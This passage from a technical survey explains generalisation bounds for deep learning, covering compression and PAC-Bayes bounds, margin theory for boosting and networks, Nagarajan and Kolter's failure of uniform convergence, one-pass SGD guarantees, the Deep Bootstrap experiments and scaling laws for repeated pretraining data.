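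Larger models also had shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, so this measure of capacity, unlike a count of the weights, is consistent with larger models generalising better. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the penalty rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. Writing out the list of selections would take impossibly long, so they computed its length without producing it. The bound remains valid because it requires only that the code exists.

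Researchers have also begun to derive generalisation bounds for later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training on problems whose answers a program can check, and compresses only the change from the pre-trained weights.

### Wilson's case that the puzzle is solved

Wilson concludes from results like these that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson argues that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail because they penalise a class for what it *could* fit. A model that can fit anything may still prefer simple functions whenever they fit the data. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on the class.

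Wilson's main example is a polynomial of very high order, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, trained with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is larger for higher powers of x, so the model uses them only when the data require it. It fits a line to points that lie on a line, but a 150th-order version can also fit pure noise exactly. Zhang and colleagues found the same combination in deep networks. Wilson also reproduces their experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that places a prior directly on functions. The Gaussian process fits all the labels, and its test error rises gradually as more of them are wrong.

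These examples show that a model can fit noise and still generalise, and that this is not unique to neural networks. PAC-Bayes bounds also provide the formal measure of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues thought was missing. Wilson adds that in the second half of double descent, larger networks fit the training data equally well but are more compressible, so the bounds can fall along with the test error.

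However, these bounds do not cover every case of harmless overfitting. Suppose that 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong, each replaced by another class at random, and that a network fits all of them. Its description must then include which labels are wrong and which classes replaced the correct ones. This takes at least 0.79 bits per image on average, so the zero-error formula gives a bound of at least 42%. More data doesn't help, because the description grows in proportion to the number of images. The best possible model would err on only 10% of new examples with the same noise, but even if the interpolating network came close to that error rate, its bound would still be at least 42%. A compressed network that ignores the wrong labels can have a much better bound, of 10% plus a small penalty, but that network does not overfit.

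### Whether a compressed copy explains the original

A similar problem affects the image bounds with clean labels. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) recomputed the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with training sets of different sizes. The compressed networks made many errors on their training data, and as the training set grew, their training error rose towards the test error while the description length hardly changed. They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because its error term is large, and that it arguably measures the quality of the compression rather than explaining why the original network generalises.

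The constant description length is the weaker of these two objections. Zhang and Louis fixed the number of trained entries at 3,500 or 10,000, and a fixed number of entries, each rounded to a few levels, takes about the same number of bits whatever the data. Lotfi and colleagues instead choose the number separately for each problem. The penalty divides the length by n, so it still shrinks with more data. But it would shrink in the same way for any model with a file of that size, so it does not reflect how hard the dataset is to learn. Zhang and Louis found that a different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the probability that random weights fit the training set, did reflect this difficulty.

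The errors on the training data are a more serious problem. A theory needs to explain why ordinary networks fit the CIFAR-10 training set exactly and still classify most test images correctly. A network with 3,500 trained entries that misclassifies many of its training images is a small model, and the older theory of capacity already explains its small gap between training and test error. Lotfi and colleagues also train this network separately, under the restriction w = w₀ + Mz, so it isn't a copy of an ordinary network.

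A guarantee for a copy carries over to the original if the two mostly agree, because the original's error is at most the copy's error plus q, the share of new inputs on which they give different answers. We can estimate q without labels. It is difficult to find a copy that is both short to describe and faithful to the original. Other methods don't use a copy. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites work by Than and Phan on non-vacuous bounds for unmodified trained networks.

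The objection is weaker for language models. In Finzi and colleagues' example, rounding the weights raises the loss by only about 0.1 nats per token, and the loss of Qiu and colleagues' student model closely follows its teacher's. The original models don't fit their training text exactly either, so there is no interpolation to explain. However, the token-level bounds apply only to new tokens in contexts already seen in training, so they don't guarantee that a model will do well on new documents.

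Even a tight bound on the original network wouldn't explain why training finds networks with short descriptions, when the same architecture can also represent so many others that fit the data but fail on new examples. The proof requires only that the trained network have a short description, and would still hold if the network had been found by guessing. Wilson suggests that solutions in flat regions are easy to find because they take up most of the space, but calls it an open question why the bias towards them is stronger in larger models.

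McAllester's slides describe a prior P that would make the bound take the training algorithm into account. P is the average of the distributions over weights that training would produce on all possible samples of size n. This is the best possible prior for a given algorithm, and it makes the average penalty equal to the mutual information between the training data and the trained weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the sample. The penalty is small if the trained weights depend little on which examples were in the sample, which is a form of algorithmic stability. But nobody can compute this prior, since it depends on the unknown source of the data.

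Finzi and colleagues trace the compressibility of language models to the curvature of the loss. Rounding the weights raises the loss only slightly when it curves steeply in only a few directions, and their measurements on Pythia models showed roughly this pattern. They have no explanation for why training produces it.

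## Margin: how confident separation limits error, and where the bounds fail

A short description of a compressed network limits the error of the original only if the two networks give the same answers on most inputs. A large margin, meaning that the correct class scores well above every other class, can guarantee this agreement. We can then round or perturb the model a little without changing its answers, so a complicated model with large margins behaves much like a simpler one. In the 1990s, theorists used this idea to explain a puzzle about boosting, a method that combines many mediocre classifiers into one accurate one.

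### Why boosting kept improving

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, gives each of the n training examples a weight, initially 1/n. With two classes, each round has three steps.

1. Train a base classifier h, such as a decision tree, on the weighted examples. Let ε be the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong.
2. Give h a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate classifiers get larger votes.
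3. Multiply the weights of the examples that h got wrong by e^α and the other weights by e^(−α). Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

If ε is 30%, then α is about 0.42, and the examples that h got wrong then have 50% of the total weight, so the next base classifier has to do better on them. The final prediction is the weighted vote of all the base classifiers.

In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues applied AdaBoost to the standard "letter" dataset. A single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds of boosting, the combined classifier made no errors on the training data and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the test error was 3.1%, even though the classifier contained more than two million tree nodes. An earlier analysis based on capacity had predicted that the test error would eventually rise.

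The training error was zero from the fifth round on, so it can't explain the later improvement, but the margins kept changing. When the votes are scaled to add up to 1, an example's margin is the total vote for the correct class minus the largest total for any wrong class. It lies between −1 and 1. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from about 7.7% after five rounds to zero after 100.

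Schapire and colleagues proved that larger margins lead to a better guarantee. Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifiers come from a finite set H. Leaving out constants and the term in δ, with high probability every weighted vote f and every θ above zero satisfy

R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + √( ln|H| · ln n / (θ²n) )

The bound does not depend on the number of base classifiers in the vote, so it doesn't get worse when AdaBoost runs for longer. If more rounds raise the margins, the bound improves.

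Like Bartlett's argument about large networks with small weights, the proof replaces the full vote f with a random sample of it. The sample contains N base classifiers, each drawn with probability equal to its share of the vote, and g is their plain average. For any one example, the chance that g differs from f by more than θ/2 in a given direction is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). With θ = 0.5 and N = 300, this is less than one in 10,000, however many classifiers the full vote contains. An example with a margin above θ under f therefore nearly always has a margin above θ/2 under g, and an example that f gets wrong nearly always has a margin below θ/2 under g. There are at most |H|^N different averages g, so the finite-class bound applies to them with N · ln|H| in place of ln|H|. Setting N to about (ln n)/θ² gives the formula above.

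Schapire and colleagues concede that the bound is too loose for quantitative predictions, and a rough calculation confirms this. The trees in their experiment had about 2,000 nodes each. If describing a tree took only one nat per node, ln|H| would be 2,000. With θ = 0.5 and 20,000 training examples, the last term would then be about 2, making the bound vacuous, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theory explains why the test error could keep falling, but it does not explain the value of 3.1%.

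For AdaBoost's worst case, the theory is now nearly exact. Suppose that every base classifier has a weighted error of at most ½ − τ. After (ln n)/τ² rounds, every training example then has a margin above τ/2. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, used this fact to prove that the risk is at most of the order

V · ln(nτ²/V) / (nτ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

where V is the VC dimension of the class of base classifiers. A lower bound from earlier work matches it over a wide range of values. With V = 10, τ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the first term is 4.6%, before constants. Some other boosting methods achieve a rate without the logarithm, so AdaBoost is not quite the best possible algorithm in the worst case. Høgsgaard's proof follows the usual argument with a ghost sample but makes that sample much smaller and considers the event that the classifier gets all of it wrong. The idea came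 from conversations with ChatGPT 5.5.

### Breiman's objection

Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation by trying to improve on AdaBoost. He proved an error bound of the order ln|H| · ln n / (θ²n), where θ is the smallest margin on any training example, and designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to make θ as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but had a higher test error.

Reyzin and Schapire reproduced this result in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006) and found a flaw in the comparison. Breiman had given all the trees the same number of leaves, but arc-gv's trees were much deeper and therefore more complex. The bound contains ln|H| as well as θ, so a larger margin need not lower it if the base classifiers also become more complex. This defence is consistent with the theory, but it means margins alone don't predict which of two boosted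 classifiers will do better.

The smallest margin is also fragile, because a single mislabelled example can determine it. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a bound that instead allows a share p of the training examples to have margins below θ. The risk exceeds p by at most the order of A + √(pA), where A = ln|H| · ln n / (θ²n). When p = 0, this is Breiman's bound. Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019), in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, constructed data on which the risk is nearly this high. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for finite H. So no bound that uses only these quantities can be much better. If a boosted classifier's error is far below the bound, something else about the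 data or the algorithm must explain it.

### Linear models: the size of the weights relative to the margin

For a linear model with weights w, let s be the lowest score y⟨w, x⟩ on any training example. Doubling w doubles s without moving the boundary, so s tells us nothing by itself. The distance from the boundary to the closest example is s/‖w‖, which stays the same. Doubling all the inputs does double this distance, but it doesn't make the classes any easier to tell apart, so we also have to divide by the length D of the longest input. The quantity that matters is therefore

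D · ‖w‖ / s

The perceptron's error bound is the square of this ratio for the best separator, divided by n + 1. A support vector machine requires s to be at least 1, so the margin is at least 1/‖w‖, as *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) explains. Minimising ‖w‖ under this constraint therefore maximises the margin.

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first margin bound for linear models in 1999. For inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of γ on every training example, their bound on the risk was of order (ln n)²/(γ²n). Later work removed the extra logarithms one by one, until Larsen and Schalburg found the exact rate in 2025.

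Their proof, like the one for boosting, replaces the model with a simpler one. It multiplies w and all the inputs by the same random matrix, which reduces them from perhaps a million coordinates to k. The chance that an inner product changes by more than γ/4 falls exponentially in γ²k, so a k of about 1/γ² times a logarithm keeps most examples on the correct side. The proof then rounds the shortened w to a grid of about e^(ck) points, for some constant c. This makes the class of separators finite, and the logarithm of its size depends on the margin instead of the original number of coordinates.

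### Rescaling a network without changing it

Measuring the size of the weights is harder in a network with several layers. The ReLU function satisfies max(cz, 0) = c · max(z, 0) for every positive c, so we can multiply all the weights going into one layer by c and divide the next layer's weights by c without changing the network's output. If the squared weights in each of these two layers add up to 100, their total is 200. Rescaling with c = 10 raises the total to 10,000 + 1 = 10,001. A generalisation measure based on this total would change fiftyfold, even though the network's predictions stay the same.

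Raw margins have a similar problem. In a ten-layer ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies all the scores, and therefore the margins, by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but doesn't change the label the network predicts for any input.

Dividing the margin by the product of the layers' spectral norms solves both problems. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor changes neither the product nor the margin, and doubling all ten layers multiplies both by 1,024, so the normalised margin stays the same in both cases.

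The normalised margin is also related to the distance between an input and the decision boundary. ReLU never moves two points further apart, so moving an input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most r times the product of the spectral norms. If an example has margin γ, the input must move at least γ/(√2 · ∏‖W_k‖) before the network changes its answer. The normalised margin equals the distance to the boundary in a linear model, but in a deep network it gives only a lower limit on that distance, and the true distance can be far greater.

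### The spectral bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky turned the normalised margin into a generalisation bound in 2017. In the form given by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the risk exceeds the share of training examples with margin at most γ by no more than

( D / (γ√n) ) · ∏ ‖W_k‖ · ( Σ ( ‖W_k − Z_k‖₂,₁ / ‖W_k‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2)

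W_k is the trained weight matrix of layer k and Z_k is its value before training. The first factor is familiar from linear models, and together with the product of spectral norms it contains the normalised margin. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's vectors, one for each unit. If the ratio inside the sum equals r in all L layers, the last factor is L^(3/2) · r, or about 32r for ten layers.

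The product of spectral norms can be far smaller than the corresponding product in the bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, which is based on sums of squared weights. For ten layers that each copy 512 numbers, the product in their bound is 3.5 × 10¹³. Each layer's spectral norm is 1, so the product in the spectral bound is also 1. The last factor in the spectral bound is only about 16,000, even if we set every Z_k to zero.

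The product still grows exponentially with depth when the spectral norms are above 1. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 contribute a factor of 1,024, and twenty contribute more than a million. The margins usually can't grow fast enough to offset this, because an input gains the full factor only if every layer stretches it as far as possible. If each of the ten layers lengthens typical inputs by a factor of 1.2, the scores grow by a factor of about 6.2, and the bound overstates the growth by a factor of about 165.

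Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound from PAC-Bayes theory. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, set out the argument. First rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm, which doesn't change the network's output. Then add random noise to the weights. If U_k is the noise in layer k, and each ‖U_k‖ is at most ‖W_k‖/L, the scores change by at most

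e · D · ∏ ‖W_k‖ · Σ ( ‖U_k‖ / ‖W_k‖ )

We then set the noise to the highest level at which, with probability at least one half, every score changes by less than γ/4. A larger margin allows more noise, which reduces the PAC-Bayes penalty.

This proof uses the same amount of noise in every direction, although a network may be very sensitive to changes in some weights and barely sensitive to changes in others. Yi and colleagues adapt the noise to this sensitivity and to the architecture. Their bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks are comparable to or tighter than earlier ones.

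### Values for trained networks

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed the spectral complexity from the 2017 bound for networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST. The width of most hidden layers ranged from 64 to 4,096 units. The generalisation gaps were between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points, while the complexities were between 2 × 10¹⁵ and 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The complexities, which are not error rates, were roughly a million times larger than an estimate of the VC dimension for the same networks. They also didn't rank the networks well, since the network with the smallest gap had the second-highest complexity.

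Li and Xu propose an alternative that depends on each layer's outputs on the data as well as on the weights. For each layer, it counts how many directions these outputs occupy to a meaningful extent. In the widest network, the last seven layers measured had 4,096 dimensions each, but the data occupied between 12 and 59 of them. The resulting complexity fell by about a quarter as the width grew from 64 to 4,096. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, it fell from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110 layers, and the measured gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points.

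This is the right trend for larger networks, and few norm-based measures show it. The values are still far too large for a useful guarantee, since dividing 2.6 million by 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 7, before constants. The version of the bound that uses only training data also depends on an assumption about how well the training set represents the directions that new data occupy. Li and Xu leave deriving this assumption from simpler ones as an open problem.

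Norm-based bounds for transformers have had the same problem with depth. They contain a factor C^L, where L is the number of layers and C is an upper limit on how much one layer can amplify a small change. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) proves a bound that lets us choose how to measure the complexity of each matrix separately, after training. The options run from the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions it uses, to the sum of its squared weights. If we choose the rank for every matrix, the factor C^L disappears. For N-by-N matrices of rank r, the bound is then of order √(rLN/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

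Sakai and Imaizumi compared simplified versions of their bound and an older one on small BERT language models, and theirs grew more slowly with depth and width. But the best version of their bound used the rank of every matrix in every model. An N-by-N matrix of rank r has about 2rN free numbers, so √(rLN/n) is roughly the square root of the number of free weights per training example. For these transformers, then, the best bound in the family is again close to one based on counting weights. They write that its absolute value is probably vacuous at this scale. Their theorem also covers only a simplified transformer, without residual connections or multiple attention heads per layer.

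### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter found a problem they consider more serious than large constants. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on 128 to 32,768 MNIST images, using SGD on one image at a time. To make the runs comparable, they stopped each one when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

As the training set size n grew, the test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43. The distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew about as fast as n. These quantities are in the numerators of the 2017 bound and the PAC-Bayes version, so both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Over the whole range, a 256-fold increase in data lowered the test error about elevenfold and raised the bounds more than fortyfold.

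Neither changing γ nor measuring distance from a point other than the initial weights removed the problem, because even two networks trained from the same initial weights on different random samples ended up further apart as n grew. The distance from the initial weights also grew with n under the squared loss, so the usual loss's tendency to keep making the weights larger is not the only cause. Larger batches lessened the problem. A crude bound based on the number of weights shrinks as 1/√n, so in this respect the norm-based bounds were worse.

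These measurements show that particular bounds fail, but a more careful bound might still succeed if it restricted the model class further, using what we know about the solutions SGD tends to find. To test this possibility, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no such restriction gives a useful bound.

### A model that generalises without uniform convergence

Each input in the example has a signal part x₁ and a noise part x₂. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so x₁ always determines the label. The noise consists of d independent normal variables with variance 32/d, where d is much larger than n, so its squared length is close to 32.

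The model is linear, with weights w₁ for the signal and w₂ for the noise, both starting at zero. One pass of gradient steps to increase y⟨w, x⟩ gives

w₁ = 2n · u and w₂ = Σ yᵢ · x₂ᵢ

where x₂ᵢ is the noise in training example i. The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are just the sum of the training noise, with signs.

When n = 1,000 and d = 10 million, the signal in a new example adds 2n · 2 · ‖u‖² = 4 to the score of the correct label. The example's noise is nearly at right angles to w₂, so it adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32 · √(n/d), or about 0.32, and the model almost never misclassifies a new example. On a training example, the signal also adds 4, but the noise is part of w₂ and adds about 32, for a total of about 36.

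Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a new dataset S′. On S′, the signal still adds 4, but the noise adds about −32. The total is about −28, so the model misclassifies every example.

Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ is exactly as likely to occur as the original training sample S. This symmetry makes any uniform convergence bound nearly vacuous. A bound that holds with probability at least 3/4 may fail on at most a quarter of all samples, so for at least half of all samples S, it must hold on both S and its mirror image S′. However narrowly we define the class, it must include the model trained on S, because training produces that model from a sample on which the bound must hold. The model's risk is at most some tiny ε, but its empirical risk on S′ is 1, so the bound on the difference between the two must be at least 1 − ε.

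We could avoid this conclusion only by excluding one sample from each mirrored pair, or half of all samples. Restricting the class to models with tiny test error doesn't help, because every model in the argument already has tiny test error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds with a different value for each model fail in the same way.

They then tested the idea on a neural network. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To construct S′, they moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. S′ again has the same distribution as a training sample, but the network misclassified every point in it.

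Pictures of the network's decision boundary showed why. The boundary bulged out around each training point far enough to take in the nearest point on the other sphere, but near new points it mostly ran between the two spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many small irregularities near the training data. These rarely affect new inputs, but a bound that must hold for all likely datasets has to allow for them.

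### What the example leaves open

The linear example is a theorem, but it is limited evidence against margin theory because its signal has length 2/√n, which makes the task harder as n grows. If the signal and the number of noise coordinates stayed fixed, the signal alone would separate the data with a fixed margin, and the ordinary linear bounds would tend to zero as n grew. The theorem shows that for each n there is some task on which uniform convergence fails, but not that a bound fails on one task as the data increase. The experiment with spheres keeps the task fixed, though its evidence comes from trained networks rather than a proof.

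The argument also relies on a harmless gap, since the model does much better on new data than on S′, and a useful guarantee only has to rule out the model doing much worse on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a purely one-sided bound. They know of no easy way to get one from the usual tools, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

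Uniform convergence can still be used for part of a proof. In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero leaves a model with only a few weights, which a standard capacity bound covers. The noise in a new example almost never changes the original model's prediction, so the guarantee carries over to that model. But this second step relies on the new noise being independent of the noise in the training data, which no bound over a class of models takes into account.

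For a deep network, we would need to know which part of the learned function is signal and which is noise. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression, added noise or further optimisation may remove the noisy part without anyone identifying it. That would explain why the best bounds apply to modified networks and are so hard to extend to the original ones.

### When only the maximum margin is enough

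The same linear example shows that a large margin can guarantee little. The training data have many separators, including one that uses only the signal and one that uses only the memorised noise. Their margins are given below, leaving out fluctuations that vanish as d grows. Here γ is the margin for weights of length 1, and D² is about 32.

| Separator | Margin γ | Share of the maximum | D²/(γ²n) | Error on new examples |
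|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 2/√n | 33% | 8 | 0% |
| Noise only | 5.66/√n | 94% | 1 | 50% |
| Both, in the best proportion | 6/√n | 100% | 0.89 | almost 0% |

The separator with the smallest margin makes no errors, while one with 94% of the maximum margin does no better than guessing. The linear bounds depend on the ratio D²/(γ²n), which is of no use for any of the three separators because it doesn't fall with n and hardly differs between the separator that does no better than guessing and the one with the maximum margin.

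A margin very close to the maximum is still enough for low error. Noise alone cannot give a separator more than 94% of the maximum margin, so any separator above that level must also use the signal. At 99% of the maximum, a weight vector of length 1 must have a component of at least about 0.2 in the direction of the signal. With n = 1,000 and d = 10 million, the signal's contribution to the score of a new example is then about seven times the standard deviation of the noise, and errors are extremely rare. In a 2023 sequel to Nagarajan and Kolter's work, Glasgow and colleagues distinguished the maximum margin from a merely large margin, which is not enough for low error.

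A proof of this kind has to compare a model's margin with the largest margin possible on the same data, and establish what a model must use to get close to that maximum. It also requires a training algorithm that gets close to it. For linear models with the logistic loss, gradient descent does so if it runs for long enough.

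## Training in one pass: when optimisation is itself the guarantee

A proof that gradient descent comes close to the maximum margin covers only the training data, so we need a second argument to extend it to new data. We don't need that second argument if SGD uses each example only once. Each step then reduces the population risk on average, so a proof that SGD converges is already a generalisation bound.

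### The convergence proof as a generalisation bound

Let w_t be the weights before step t, and g_t the gradient of the loss on the example used at that step. In a single pass, w_t depends only on earlier examples, so the next example is as new to the model as any test example. The expected loss on that example is therefore the risk R(w_t), and the expected value of g_t is the gradient of the risk, ∇R(w_t).

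Hardt and Recht turn this into a bound by following the distance from the weights to w\*, the weights with the lowest risk. After a step of size η,

‖w_{t+1} − w\*‖² = ‖w_t − w\*‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w\*⟩ + η²‖g_t‖²

Averaging over the new example replaces g_t in the middle term by ∇R(w_t). If the risk is a convex function of the weights, it lies above its tangent at w_t, and so

⟨∇R(w_t), w_t − w\*⟩ ≥ R(w_t) − R(w\*)

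Suppose no gradient is longer than G. Each step then lowers the expected squared distance by at least 2η times the current excess risk, minus η²G². If training starts from zero, the total decrease cannot exceed ‖w\*‖². Over n steps, the average excess risk is therefore at most

‖w\*‖² / (2ηn) + ηG²/2

The step size η = ‖w\*‖/(G√n) makes these two terms equal, and their sum is G‖w\*‖/√n. Convexity also ensures that the average of all the weight vectors, w̄, has a risk no higher than their average risk.

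For a linear model, the gradient is the input multiplied by the slope of the loss. If the slope is at most C and inputs have length at most D, then G = CD and

E[R(w̄)] ≤ R(w\*) + CD‖w\*‖ / √n

With the hinge loss, C is 1. If some boundary separates the whole source with margin γ, we can choose a w\* of length 1/γ that has zero risk. The chance of an error on a new example is then at most D/(γ√n). In the perceptron example, this bound is 10%. The perceptron's own bound is tighter, but this one also covers data that no boundary separates, and it doesn't require the model to fit its training data. The best step size depends on the unknown length of w\*, but a guess that is off by a factor of two only raises the bound from 10% to 12.5%.

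This proof does not use the empirical risk. On a second pass, w_t already depends on the example used at step t, so g_t no longer equals ∇R(w_t) on average. The same calculation bounds only the empirical risk, and we need algorithmic stability or a similar argument to bound the gap between empirical and population risk.

Deep networks don't satisfy the convexity condition. A fresh example still gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the risk, and small enough steps on a smooth loss still lower the risk on average until the weights reach a region where the risk is nearly flat. But the proof no longer shows that the risk there is close to the lowest possible, so the unproved part for a deep network trained in one pass concerns optimisation.

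### Language models that see most text once

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, on a huge collection of text. According to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), most language models make only about one pass through this text. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, points out that during a single pass, the loss on each new batch, measured before the model updates on it, is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text, so the training curve is in effect a test curve.

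This is slightly different from the gap defined at the start, which compares the *finished* model's loss on new text with its loss on text it has trained on. The finished model has updated once on every training text, so it does somewhat better on those texts. One small update among many usually makes little difference, so the gap should be close to zero but not exactly zero. The estimate also assumes that the texts come in random order and that new text comes from the same source, with the same share of near-duplicates.

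If the generalisation gap is small, techniques for reducing it should not help. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout made models worse at predicting text, at judging grammar and at answering questions after fine-tuning. Many researchers had credited the noise that small batches add to SGD with steering networks towards solutions that generalise. In *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023), Vyas, Morwani and colleagues found no such effect in single-pass training on images and text, though small batches did save computation.

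The remaining question is how fast the risk falls. Engineers answer it with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. The best known is the Chinchilla law of 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of weights, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that E is the part of the loss due to the unpredictability of language, the second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Unlike a capacity bound, this formula gives a lower loss for a larger model. But it summarises measurements, and nobody has derived it for real language models from a convergence theorem. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*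 that a theory of the training process is emerging which would explain such regularities.

### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

Image classifiers usually make many passes over a small dataset, so the one-pass argument doesn't cover them. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, asked how much worse this is than training on fresh data. They trained each network twice with the same code and the same number of steps. In the "Real World" it reused a fixed training set, and in the "Ideal World" every batch was new. Then

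risk in the Real World = risk in the Ideal World + bootstrap error

where the bootstrap error is simply the difference between the two. They prefer this to the usual split into empirical risk and gap because the empirical risk of an interpolating network is zero, which leaves the gap equal to the whole risk.

The Ideal World needs far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues used an image generator to make six million similar pictures and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. Real World networks made up to 100 passes over 50,000 of these pictures, and Ideal World networks made one pass over five million. Both runs stopped early if the Real World training error fell to 1%, because a network hardly changes once it has fitted its training data. The researchers compared *soft error*, which is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class.

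The Real World and Ideal World networks ended with similar soft errors, although the Ideal World networks had seen 100 times as many different pictures. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, the two errors were often within 3% of each other. A second test used ImageNet photographs of hunting dogs and birds. The Real World networks made 120 passes over 10,000 images. To approximate fresh data, the Ideal World networks made just under eight passes over 155,000 images, with random crops and flips.

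These results bear on the large differences between architectures in the random-label study. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both fitted 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also lowered the risk much faster in the Ideal World, where neither network could memorise a training set, and each network's test error was nearly the same in both worlds. The number of weights alone can't explain why the convolutional network did better, but its faster learning can.

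More training data helped mainly because the network took longer to fit it all and so kept improving for longer. Data augmentation had a similar effect. With random labels, the networks in both worlds do no better than chance, because fresh random labels contain nothing to learn. The comparison therefore passes the first of the four tests above.

The bootstrap error is measured, and no theorem guarantees that it will be small. It was larger with little data or without augmentation, and it can be large even for linear regression. The result also depends on the measure. Soft error was close in the two worlds, but test loss was far higher in the Real World, because networks that have fitted their training data become extremely confident, even when they are wrong. A neural network labelled the main dataset, which may make the task unusually easy for other networks. The experiments also do not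 explain why convolutional networks learn images so quickly.

### Repeating text when fresh text runs short

Language models are now losing the advantage of a single pass. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers can use the extra computation to train larger models or to make more passes through the same text.

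The first large study of further passes was encouraging. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion weights. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They replaced T in the Chinchilla law by an effective number of tokens,

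U + 15U · (1 − e^(−r/15))

where U is the number of different tokens and r is the number of passes after the first. Four passes are then worth about 3.7U fresh tokens, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

In this formula, further passes can stop helping but can never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues did see the loss rise in some runs, and expected suitable regularisation to prevent it. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 passes reached its lowest validation loss on pass 16. The loss then rose for the rest of training, ending well above its level after one pass. This result is much less favourable to repeated passes than the Deep Bootstrap results, perhaps partly because researchers judge language models by their loss, the measure on which the two worlds diverged.

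Lovelace and colleagues allow for such harm by keeping the Chinchilla law, counting repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adding a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P · r · N/U

with one fitted constant P. It grows with the number of weights per different token, much as a capacity bound would. They tested the fullest version of their law by training the models that it and the earlier laws predicted would be best. With 500 million different tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, their choice was 2.2 billion weights and three passes. The model ended up as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens. The choice based on the 2023 formula, 950 million weights and seven passes, gave 19.3.

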